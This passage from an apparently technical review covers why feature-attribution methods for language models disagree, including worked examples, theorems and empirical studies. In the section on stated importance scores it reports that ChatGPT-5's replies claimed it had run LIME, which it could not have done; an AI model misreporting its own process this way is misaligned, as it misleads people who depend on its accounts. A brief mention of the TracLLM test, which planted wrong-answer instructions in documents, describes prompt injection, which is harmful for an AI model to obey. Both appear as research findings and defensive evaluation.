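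On photographs, agreement varied with the size of the units being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Since the methods changed along with the units, this comparison can't separate the effect of unit size from the effect of the method. The closest parallel in text is the choice between scoring words and scoring phrases.

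### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting COMPAS explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs and judged how much the explanations agreed. Although the researchers had picked the pairs for their high disagreement, participants said in 32% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely agreed.

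Participants who saw any disagreement could pick the explanation they would rely on or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it appeared in, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. In 33% of the reasons they gave, participants cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, often without referring to the explanation they were shown. In 32%, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. In another 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

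Fourteen participants also said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and two used a separate measure of how well an explanation fits the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or are uncertain, but that is only 12 people.

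### Newer measurements on language models

Most current language models are decoders, which are transformers that write text one token at a time. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The model picked an answer and then wrote an explanation of it. The researchers used the same explainer to compute how much each token in the question contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the written explanation. A high correlation between the two sets of scores would mean that the answer and the explanation depend on the same words.

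The result depended heavily on the explainer. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. A researcher using only LIME would conclude that the explanations have little to do with the answers, while one using only Integrated Gradients would conclude that they are more closely related.

Neither figure is easy to interpret alone. LIME used 500 samples, and the sampling noise would lower any correlation. Integrated Gradients has no sampling noise, but it may give some words high scores whatever the model writes, which would raise the correlation. Comparing the answer's attribution with that of an unrelated explanation for the same question would show how large this increase is.

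Admoni and colleagues also took five written explanations per question and compared the best with the worst. For the larger model with LIME on one dataset, the average correlation was 0.32 for the best and 0.05 for the worst. They prefer Spearman to cosine similarity partly because it produces this kind of spread. But noise can also produce a wide spread. Five sets of random scores on 75 tokens would have the same average gap of 0.27 between the highest and lowest correlation.

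Some of the spread does seem to be real, because when the researchers fine-tuned the models to prefer the explanations with higher correlations, the improvement carried over to other datasets. It did not carry over from one explainer to the other, which is indirect evidence that LIME and Integrated Gradients measure different things in these models too.

The mean cosine similarities were only 0.02 to 0.16, even where the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.4. Admoni and colleagues attribute this to cosine's sensitivity to scale, but multiplying a whole attribution by a positive number doesn't change the cosine. The gap must therefore come from the relative sizes of the scores or from their means. A few very large scores on different tokens would be enough to cause it.

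*DMDIntel* (2026) compares explainers more directly, listing the tokens that several methods rank highest in example sentences on Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For a negative sentence, SHAP ranks "trash" first on the Llama model. SHAP recovers several tokens from the paper's reference lists, while Integrated Gradients matches those lists worst. The examples can illustrate disagreement between methods, but there are too few of them to show how common it is.

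Explanation methods can also score a model's internal features instead of its input tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components. On SST-2, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another across 116 features. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the features, had correlations of at most 0.04 with all three. SHAP and gradient methods can therefore agree well in some settings, though here they were explaining a small classifier built on the features.

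*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* found a negligible rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods. Only the embedding-based methods ranked the training examples similarly to one another, so the shared use of gradients did not make methods agree here either.

### Importance scores that models state themselves

A language model can also generate importance scores when prompted, which takes far less computation than running LIME or SHAP. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested such scores from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. The model output its decision and a score for each field or word in the same reply.

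The researchers asked for the scores with three prompts: one with no examples, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's tau between the field rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Each prompt is a different input, so a model might actually use the fields differently with each prompt. But a model that ranked a product's name above its price whatever the record contained would get a positive tau.

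Field scores and word scores also agreed poorly. When Teofili and colleagues averaged the stated word scores within each field and compared the resulting ranking with the stated field ranking, tau was often close to zero. CERTA, an explainer that swaps in values from other records until the decision changes, had higher but still low agreement between the two levels, with an average tau of 0.15 on ChatGPT-5, 0.21 on Llama and 0.35 on Claude.

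Teofili and colleagues compared stated and computed scores with a removal test instead of a correlation. They removed the highest-scored fields or words in steps, measured the model's performance at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means performance fell faster. The areas were 0.13 to 0.32 for stated scores and consistently below 0.1 for CERTA and LEMON, a method based on LIME. Identical rankings would have produced identical areas, so the stated and computed rankings must differ, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

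The researchers also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, collecting 20 replies per model. ChatGPT-5's replies usually said that it had run LIME, though several described the values as placeholders. Llama's replies described many incompatible procedures. Claude's described a rule of thumb, scoring fields by whether the two records differed on them, and said that it had not run LIME. These descriptions may be no more reliable than the scores. ChatGPT-5 can't have run LIME, however, because LIME needs the model's output on many altered copies of the input, and ChatGPT-5 had produced its scores in a single reply.

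## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Explanation methods disagree mainly because they measure different things. Two methods can rank the tokens in opposite orders even if neither makes an error and both explain the same output of the same model. Sampling noise and retraining can add to the disagreement, but methods can disagree without them. Some methods also tend to favour certain kinds of words or positions in the text.

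### An exact example

Suppose a sentiment model's score for a review depends on three words, where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$$

The review contains the words "superb", "wonderful" and "funny". Having "superb", "wonderful" or both adds 1 to the score, and "funny" always adds 0.3, so the review scores 1.3. The baseline is an empty review, which scores 0.

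Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time. Deleting "superb" leaves the score unchanged at 0 + 1 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.3, as does deleting "wonderful". Deleting "funny" lowers the score to 1, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0.3).

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its input. The derivatives are $1 - x_2$, $1 - x_1$ and 0.3. With all three words present, every input is 1, so the scores are 0, 0 and 0.3.

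Shapley values average a word's effect over all orders of adding the words. "Superb" adds 1 if it comes before "wonderful" and 0 if after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the two words get 0.5 each. "Funny" gets 0.3.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). At the point $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$, the derivative for "superb" is $1 - \alpha$, and

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

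"Wonderful" also gets ½, and "funny" gets 0.3 because its derivative is constant.

| Explainer | superb | wonderful | funny | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The deviations from the mean are (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2) for leave-one-out and (0.067, 0.067, −0.133) for Shapley values. One list is a negative multiple of the other, so the Pearson correlation is −1, as are Spearman's coefficient and tau-b. With three words and the same two tied in both attributions, the correlation could only have been 1 or −1, so its size means little. But its sign reflects a real disagreement, because "funny" is the most important word in one attribution and the least important in the other.

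Both attributions are correct. Leave-one-out gives the effect of deleting one word from this review, and deleting "superb" would change nothing. Shapley values divide the full 1.3 among the words, and giving nothing to "superb" and "wonderful" would leave 1.0 of it unexplained. An editor deciding which single word to cut needs the leave-one-out scores, but Shapley values better explain why the review scored so much higher than an empty one.

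Leave-one-out can also overcount if someone reads its scores as shares of the total. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1x_2$, in which two words have an effect only together. Deleting either word removes the whole effect, so leave-one-out gives each word 1, although the total is only 1. Shapley values give each word ½.

These differences disappear in a model that adds up a fixed effect for each word, because all four methods then give each word that effect. So if leave-one-out and exact Shapley values differ despite using the same baseline, the words must interact.

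### The choices that define an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that researchers often leave unstated. Changing just one of these choices can change the ranking. For the explainers above, the choices are the output score, the baseline, the path, the perturbation distribution and the value function. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method tries and how much each one counts. For methods like DeepLIFT that pass scores back through the network layer by layer, Sarpong and Commey also list the conservation rule.

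Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a review containing only "superb", the method gives (0, 0, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which matches leave-one-out. This happens because "superb" doesn't change along the path, and "wonderful" adds nothing once "superb" is there.

**Path.** A path from the empty review that adds all of "superb" before any of "wonderful" gives (1, 0, 0.3), and the reverse order gives (0, 1, 0.3). A straight-line path treats the two words equally.

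**Perturbation distribution.** When a regression like LIME's is fitted to many copies of the review that keep each word with probability $p$, its coefficients are $1 - p$ for both "superb" and "wonderful" and 0.3 for "funny". At $p = 0.5$ these match the Shapley values. At $p = 0.9$ they are (0.1, 0.1, 0.3), which gives the same ranking as leave-one-out. The order reverses at $p = 0.7$, so which word looks most important can depend on how many words the software deletes. Giving more weight to copies close to the original, as LIME does, has a similar effect to raising $p$.

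Methods can disagree because they use different value functions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "San" is present and 0 otherwise, ignoring "Francisco", and that the two words always occur together, in half of all texts. An interventional value function fills in a missing word from other texts, whatever the remaining words are. "San" then gets 0.5, the difference between a score of 1 and the average score, and "Francisco" gets 0. A conditional value function uses only texts that contain the words already known to be present. Knowing that "Francisco" is present reveals that "San" is too, so each word gets 0.25. Giving credit to "Francisco", which the model never uses, may be reasonable for someone studying which words predict the score, but it is misleading for someone checking which words the model uses.

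Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show how much the baseline matters for numerical tabular data. They simulated an outcome equal to $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2, and trained a network to predict it. Suppose the network has learned the formula perfectly and the input has $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$. A zero baseline gives these features scores of 1 and 2.5, which ranks $X_2$ higher, while a baseline of average values gives 1 and 0.5, which ranks $X_1$ higher. The plain gradient gives both features a score of 1.

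Koenen and Wright also compared methods on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. Apart from plain gradients, the methods largely agreed on how a feature's score varied from person to person, but they disagreed on the order of the features for any one person. Different baselines can produce this pattern. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's score by the same amount for everyone, which leaves the correlation across people unchanged but can reorder the features within each person. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from how methods measure effects, not from differences in their quality. However, the effects in their simulations are additive, while words in a transformer interact, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement on text.

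Sarpong and Commey generalize this reasoning, arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it "reflects the choices, not the model". This is a good warning against treating disagreement as evidence that one of the methods is wrong, but it goes too far. In the three-word example, the methods disagree only because the model treats "superb" and "wonderful" as substitutes, so someone who knows what each method measures can learn this about the model from the disagreement.

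For practical use, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking three things before reporting that methods disagree:

- whether both methods explain the same output score and score the same units, such as tokens or words
- whether they use the same value function and baseline
- how far each result is from one computed with a larger budget of samples or steps

Many published comparisons would fail the second check. For example, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP measure different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to match.

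### Changing the question for one explainer

Even a single explanation method can give different results if the question changes. Nguyen calls a full statement of the question an "Attribution Contract". It specifies the model score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates the text, and which features can receive a score.

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that wrote short answers to 120 factual questions. The model and prompts stayed the same. The table compares the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens:

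| Change | Spearman | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit to log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit to probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability to probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated tokens eligible to held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A logit is the model's raw score for one candidate token, before the model converts all the candidates' scores into probabilities. If a word in the prompt raises every candidate's logit equally, it gets credit when the method is explaining the logit but not when it is explaining the log-probability, because the probabilities haven't changed.

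The low agreement between log-probability and probability is more surprising, since one always rises with the other. At any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. Gradient times input would therefore rank the tokens identically for both. So would leave-one-out, because the deletion that lowers one the most also lowers the other the most. But Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path on which the probability changes. Using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the output token is likely, which can reorder the prompt tokens.

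The last row of the table concerns the model's own earlier output. When a model writes the fourth word of an answer, the first three words are part of its input and can receive attribution. In Nguyen's test, they received a larger share than the question:

| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution |
|---|---:|
| Chat template | 36% |
| Answer so far | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

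Nguyen warns against reading such a result as an explanation of how the prompt led to the answer, a mistake he calls the "self-attribution fallacy". Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution for it goes to the preceding words of the summary. A reader might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find which parts of the document contributed, one should hold those earlier words fixed and attribute only to the document. This still leaves out the document's indirect influence through the earlier words.

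The correlations in Nguyen's study may be partly due to numerical problems. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The model can switch experts along the path, causing jumps in the output that gradients don't capture. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, but the median error was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the error at 200 steps to 17%. Computing the same score twice, with different numbers of steps, and comparing the results would show how much of the reordering comes from this problem. The exact correlations may therefore not hold for other models, although the reasons for the reordering are general.

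### Preferences for certain words and positions

Methods also differ in the kinds of tokens they tend to select. In their follow-up study of phrases, Kamp and colleagues compared the top four tokens from six explainers on a DistilBERT model that classified how pairs of sentences were related. Punctuation made up about 10% of the selections for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. The plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP did not show this tendency to select punctuation.

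The contrast was sharpest in two-word phrases such as "the ships", where the plain gradient and gradient times input often selected different words. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 of these phrases in which both methods had selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient times input selected "the" or another determiner.

The researchers argue that the preference for punctuation probably comes from the methods. Nearly every input consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop, so a full stop can't indicate the right label. But a token can affect the output without distinguishing the labels. A model trained on text that always contains full stops might behave very differently when one is missing, and a method that compares the input with a zero baseline could correctly detect that effect. The preference would then reflect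 how the model behaves, which some methods detect and others do not.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to isolate such preferences by making the task unlearnable. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on this data ten times each and recorded which token each of six explainers ranked first. Because no token or position carried any information about the label, they treated an even distribution of top-ranked tokens as unbiased. They measured bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance from that distribution, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

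The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its position-bias distance was 0.66, compared with 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.07 for LIME. The gradient strongly favoured the start of the text, while Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but preferred full stops to commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18.

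These results show that a top-ranked token need not carry any information about the right answer. The explanation may still be faithful, because a model trained on random labels still computes an output, and that output may be most sensitive to the first token. The researchers acknowledge that distance from an even distribution reflects both the model's bias and the method's. Comparing methods on the same models removes differences between models, but it doesn't show which method is right. If the gradient is largest at the start of the text, the plain gradient method is correct to rank those tokens highest, even though LIME measures something else and produces a different ranking.

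The same paper includes a task that the models could learn, detecting statements about causes, on which both had F1 scores above 0.98. Each text joined three sentences of the same class, and each set of three was tested in all six possible orders. If one sentence had the strongest signal wherever it appeared, the top-ranked token would fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. BERT may rely more on what it reads last, since any of the three sentences is enough to identify the class. On ModernBERT's causal texts, however, the distance from an even split was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. Both methods were applied to the same texts and models, so that gap must come from the methods.

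The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution in all six cases for position and in four of six for token type. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. But some of this pattern follows from geometry, because if most methods are close to an even distribution, the one furthest from it will usually also be the furthest from the rest.

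### What the impossibility theorems prove

Later papers sometimes cite a theorem from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, as a proof that disagreement is unavoidable. The theorem is about something else: what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from certain attributions. It covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
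- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting a fall, and specificity the probability of correctly recognising a rise, each for the model on which the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on such attributions,

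$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

A model with one feature shows why methods can disagree. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ therefore both get an attribution of 1, although their slopes at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1. The attribution depends only on the two endpoints, so it can't show whether the function is increasing or decreasing at the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

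The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include such functions, as neural networks usually are. It also requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood of interest, and features that take more than a few values. It therefore doesn't apply to linear models, or directly to words that are either present or absent, but a similar problem arises with such words. The model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3$ has the same Shapley values as the three-word model above. Deleting "superb" would lower its score by 0.5, but wouldn't change the earlier model's score. A user can't tell from the Shapley values alone which will happen.

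Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, since a guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most models. For one simple family of polynomials, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for a feature's effect between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding this direction and at detecting whether a feature had any effect. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data but not on images. The gradient does have a guarantee for such questions, but only for sufficiently small changes to the input.

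Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a form of faithfulness, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The first claim is a loose but defensible summary if "faithfulness" means reliably revealing local behaviour. The second does not follow, because the theorem doesn't compare methods. Every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score on the models used in the proof, so these methods agree perfectly there even though their scores are uninformative about the feature's local effect.

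Nguyen summarises the theorem correctly and adds that it doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where the method's scores don't add up to the change in the output. But this lack of completeness doesn't make the scores any better at revealing local behaviour.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since Shapley values satisfy both. Their own theorem is a separate result about features that are strongly correlated, or collinear. It says that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

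- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of adding up to the output.

The proof starts with two trained models, one that gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$ and one that gives $k$ more than $j$. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for the second model, so it is unfaithful to that model.

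The argument depends mainly on the assumption that there are two equally accurate models that rank the same two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that collinear features make this likely. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them in a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate, with their importance reversed. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio might trade places in a credit model's importance ranking when a lender retrains it. They propose averaging importance over many models, ideally 25 or more, and reporting ties between features that can't be separated.

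The theorem applies to overall importance across retrained models, so it doesn't explain why two methods disagree about one prediction by one model. With a fixed model, a ranking can follow that model's importance scores exactly, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

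## Does high agreement show that explanations are faithful?

High agreement alone doesn't show that explanations are faithful. Explainers often share gradients, baselines or code, so they can agree because they make the same mistakes. Agreement is stronger evidence when the explainers work in different ways, but researchers can rarely measure how independent the explainers' errors are.

### The argument from convergence

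The case for trusting agreement comes from an argument in the philosophy of science, which *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) examines in detail. The physicist Jean Perrin compared very different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and the results matched. If molecules did not exist, that would be a very unlikely coincidence. Similarly, if gradients, word deletion and Shapley values all rank "moving" highest, the match probably has a cause, and the most obvious candidate is that the model relies on "moving".

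Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model relies mainly on "moving", and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the findings that two explainers rank it first. Stegenga and Menon show that the second finding is sure to add support if each finding supports $H$ by itself and

$$P(E_1 \,\&\, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)$$

with the same equation holding when $H$ is false. For example, suppose each explainer ranks "moving" first with probability 0.6 if $H$ is true and 0.2 if it is false. Someone who starts out thinking $H$ is 50% likely should raise that to 75% after one finding and 90% after two. But if the second explainer always copies the first, its finding adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%.

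The condition for when $H$ is false is easier to overlook. Two explainers might both rank "moving" first even though the model barely uses it, perhaps because the word's embedding contains unusually large numbers. In that case, the model's behaviour would not explain either ranking.

Biologists made a mistake of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, when electron and light microscopes both seemed to show a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think the structure was an artefact of sample preparation, a step the different methods shared. Stegenga and Menon contrast this with the 1944 evidence that DNA could transfer traits between bacteria. Six kinds of test supported that conclusion, but all of them used the same purified substance, which critics suspected contained traces of protein. The conclusion turned out to be right. A shared weakness therefore makes agreement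 weaker evidence for a conclusion, but doesn't make the conclusion false.

### How much shared errors matter

Suppose that each token has a correct score for some precisely stated question, and that each of $m$ explainers returns this score plus an error. The errors have variance $s^2$, and any two explainers' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error combines $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

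$$\frac{m s^2 + m(m-1)\,r s^2}{m^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

Averaging five explainers with independent errors reduces the error variance from $s^2$ to $0.2s^2$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls to $0.84s^2$, about what 1.2 independent explainers would give. Adding more explainers with the same correlation cannot bring it below $0.8s^2$.

An agreement score doesn't reveal $r$, because two attributions can correlate through the correct scores or through shared errors. If the correct scores have variance $V$ and are unrelated to the errors, the expected correlation between two explainers is

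$$\frac{V + r s^2}{V + s^2}$$

Two very different situations can therefore produce the same agreement. Here $V = 1$:

| Explainers | Error variance | Error correlation | Agreement | Correlation with correct scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate, independent errors | 0.11 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Inaccurate, shared errors | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Explanation methods can agree because they are all faithful or because they share the same errors. To tell which, a researcher would have to know the correct scores, and would then have no need to rely on agreement. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, measure agreement between explainers on text classifiers. They concede that using it to judge faithfulness assumes that most of the methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify. They still think agreement adds credibility when researchers combine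 it with other tests.

### Explainers that share their errors

Some explainers are almost the same method, so counting them separately can inflate average agreement. Jukić and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1 on all four datasets when applied to a BiLSTM. On a question-classification dataset, the mean Kendall's tau across the six pairs of their four explainers was 0.37. Counting DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP as one method reduces it to 0.31.

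The overlap depends on the model. On DistilBERT, the same two methods had a tau of only 0.16 to 0.28. Explainers can also share errors without sharing a formula. If padding makes a model behave strangely, both leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP will measure that behaviour when they use padding to remove words. A bug that shifts every score by one token would affect all the explainers in the same library.

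Some explanations of image classifiers look consistent but don't depend on what they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The explanations from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change, so agreement between these two methods would not be evidence that either reflects what the network has learned.

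*When Explanations Lie* (2019) identified a similar flaw in a larger group of methods, which pass relevance scores backwards through the network using modified rules. With exceptions such as DeepLIFT, these methods produced almost the same image for every class, because different starting scores became nearly identical on the way back through the layers.

### A test with a hidden message

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* that many explainers for language models can share a weakness. They hid a sentence giving the password to the zone of Hagazin, "Yin", in a long, unrelated text. They then asked the model for the password, checked that it answered correctly, and used seven existing explainers to attribute the word "Yin" to the tokens in the prompt.

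The hit ratio is the share of the total score assigned to the system prompt, the hidden message and the final question. The rest of the prompt is distractor text. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over different positions of the hidden message. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, AtMan suppresses attention to individual tokens, and AT2 fits a linear model.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
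|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |

Even AT2, the best of the existing methods, placed almost 80% of its score on distractors at 1,000 tokens and over 93% at 4,000. Zhang and colleagues report that much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence and paragraph breaks. If several explainers give high scores to the same irrelevant words, their agreement will increase. But the hit ratio doesn't measure whether the methods misplaced their scores on the same tokens, so the study shows that they share a weakness, not that this weakness produced high agreement.

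Part of the decline with length occurs because longer prompts contain more distractors. If every token received the same score, the hit ratio would still fall from 7.5% to 1.9%. AT2's hit ratio was 2.8 times this uniform baseline at 1,000 tokens, 4.9 times at 3,000, and 3.5 times at 4,000. On another model, Mistral-7B, it was 2.8 times the baseline at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000.

A ranking can also be correct when the hit ratio is low. At 1,000 tokens, about 75 tokens count as relevant and 925 as distractors. AT2's hit ratio of 21% means that the average relevant token received about 3.3 times the score of the average distractor. All 75 relevant tokens could still rank at the top, with small scores on the many distractors adding up to most of the total.

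The test also assumes that the distractors have no effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues consider this true by construction, since the answer appears only in the hidden message. But the distractors could change the probability the model assigns to "Yin", and a faithful explainer would then have to give them some of the score. Replacing the distractors and measuring that probability again would check this directly.

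Zhang and colleagues also propose a competing method, Attention Bias Optimization. It learns how much extra attention the model should give each token to make the answer more likely, and a penalty keeps most of these increases small. Its hit ratio on LLaMA-2-7B was 42% at 1,000 tokens and 19% at 4,000. The hit ratio is higher for methods that give most tokens scores near zero, so the penalty gives this method an advantage.

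A separate test doesn't depend on that assumption about distractors. The researchers deleted the 95% of tokens that each method ranked lowest. Qwen3-14B then answered 51.2% of questions correctly with the tokens their method kept, compared with 36.2% with the tokens AT2 kept. When they deleted only half of the tokens, the two methods were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.2%.

Some existing explainers work on long inputs. *TracLLM* (2025) inserted instructions to give a wrong answer into documents averaging over 10,000 words, then tested which methods could find the 100-word passages containing them. On two datasets, about 95% of the passages identified by a simple method that shows the model one passage at a time were correct, compared with about 5% for a gradient method. Scoring whole passages is easier than scoring tokens, but the results also show why it is risky to trust whichever explanation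 most methods support. Several gradient methods could agree with one another here and outnumber the more accurate method.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to solve the disagreement problem by changing the model instead of the explainers. They added an agreement term to the loss, the number that training tries to minimise:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\,\rho + (1-\mu)\,r_P\big]$$

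$L_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors, and $\rho$ and $r_P$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two explainers' attributions. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that version would reduce agreement. Training requires derivatives and ranks don't have them, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used a smooth approximation of ranking.

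In one study, researchers trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using a loss that rewarded agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods on new data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. Chance agreement is 50%, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from barely agreeing to agreeing moderately well.

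The cost in accuracy was small at $\lambda = 0.5$ and usually larger at 0.75. These figures use $\mu = 0.75$:

| Dataset | Normal training | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ | Linear model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

The choice of correlation also affects accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and only the Pearson term, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

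The researchers also worried that the new models might produce agreement by making the explanations uninformative. To check, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explainer's top five included at least one of them. Five features picked by chance would include an added feature more than 98% of the time. For LIME on Electricity, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% with agreement training. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1% to 0.1%.

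Agreement training had mixed effects on how often explainers ranked random features near the top. Across the three datasets and six explainers, the rate fell in 12 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in five. All five increases were on California Housing, where SHAP's rate went from 8.7% to 20.4%. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that agreement training had not corrupted the explanations. The test also can't show whether an explainer ranks the useful features correctly, since it only detects random ones near the top.

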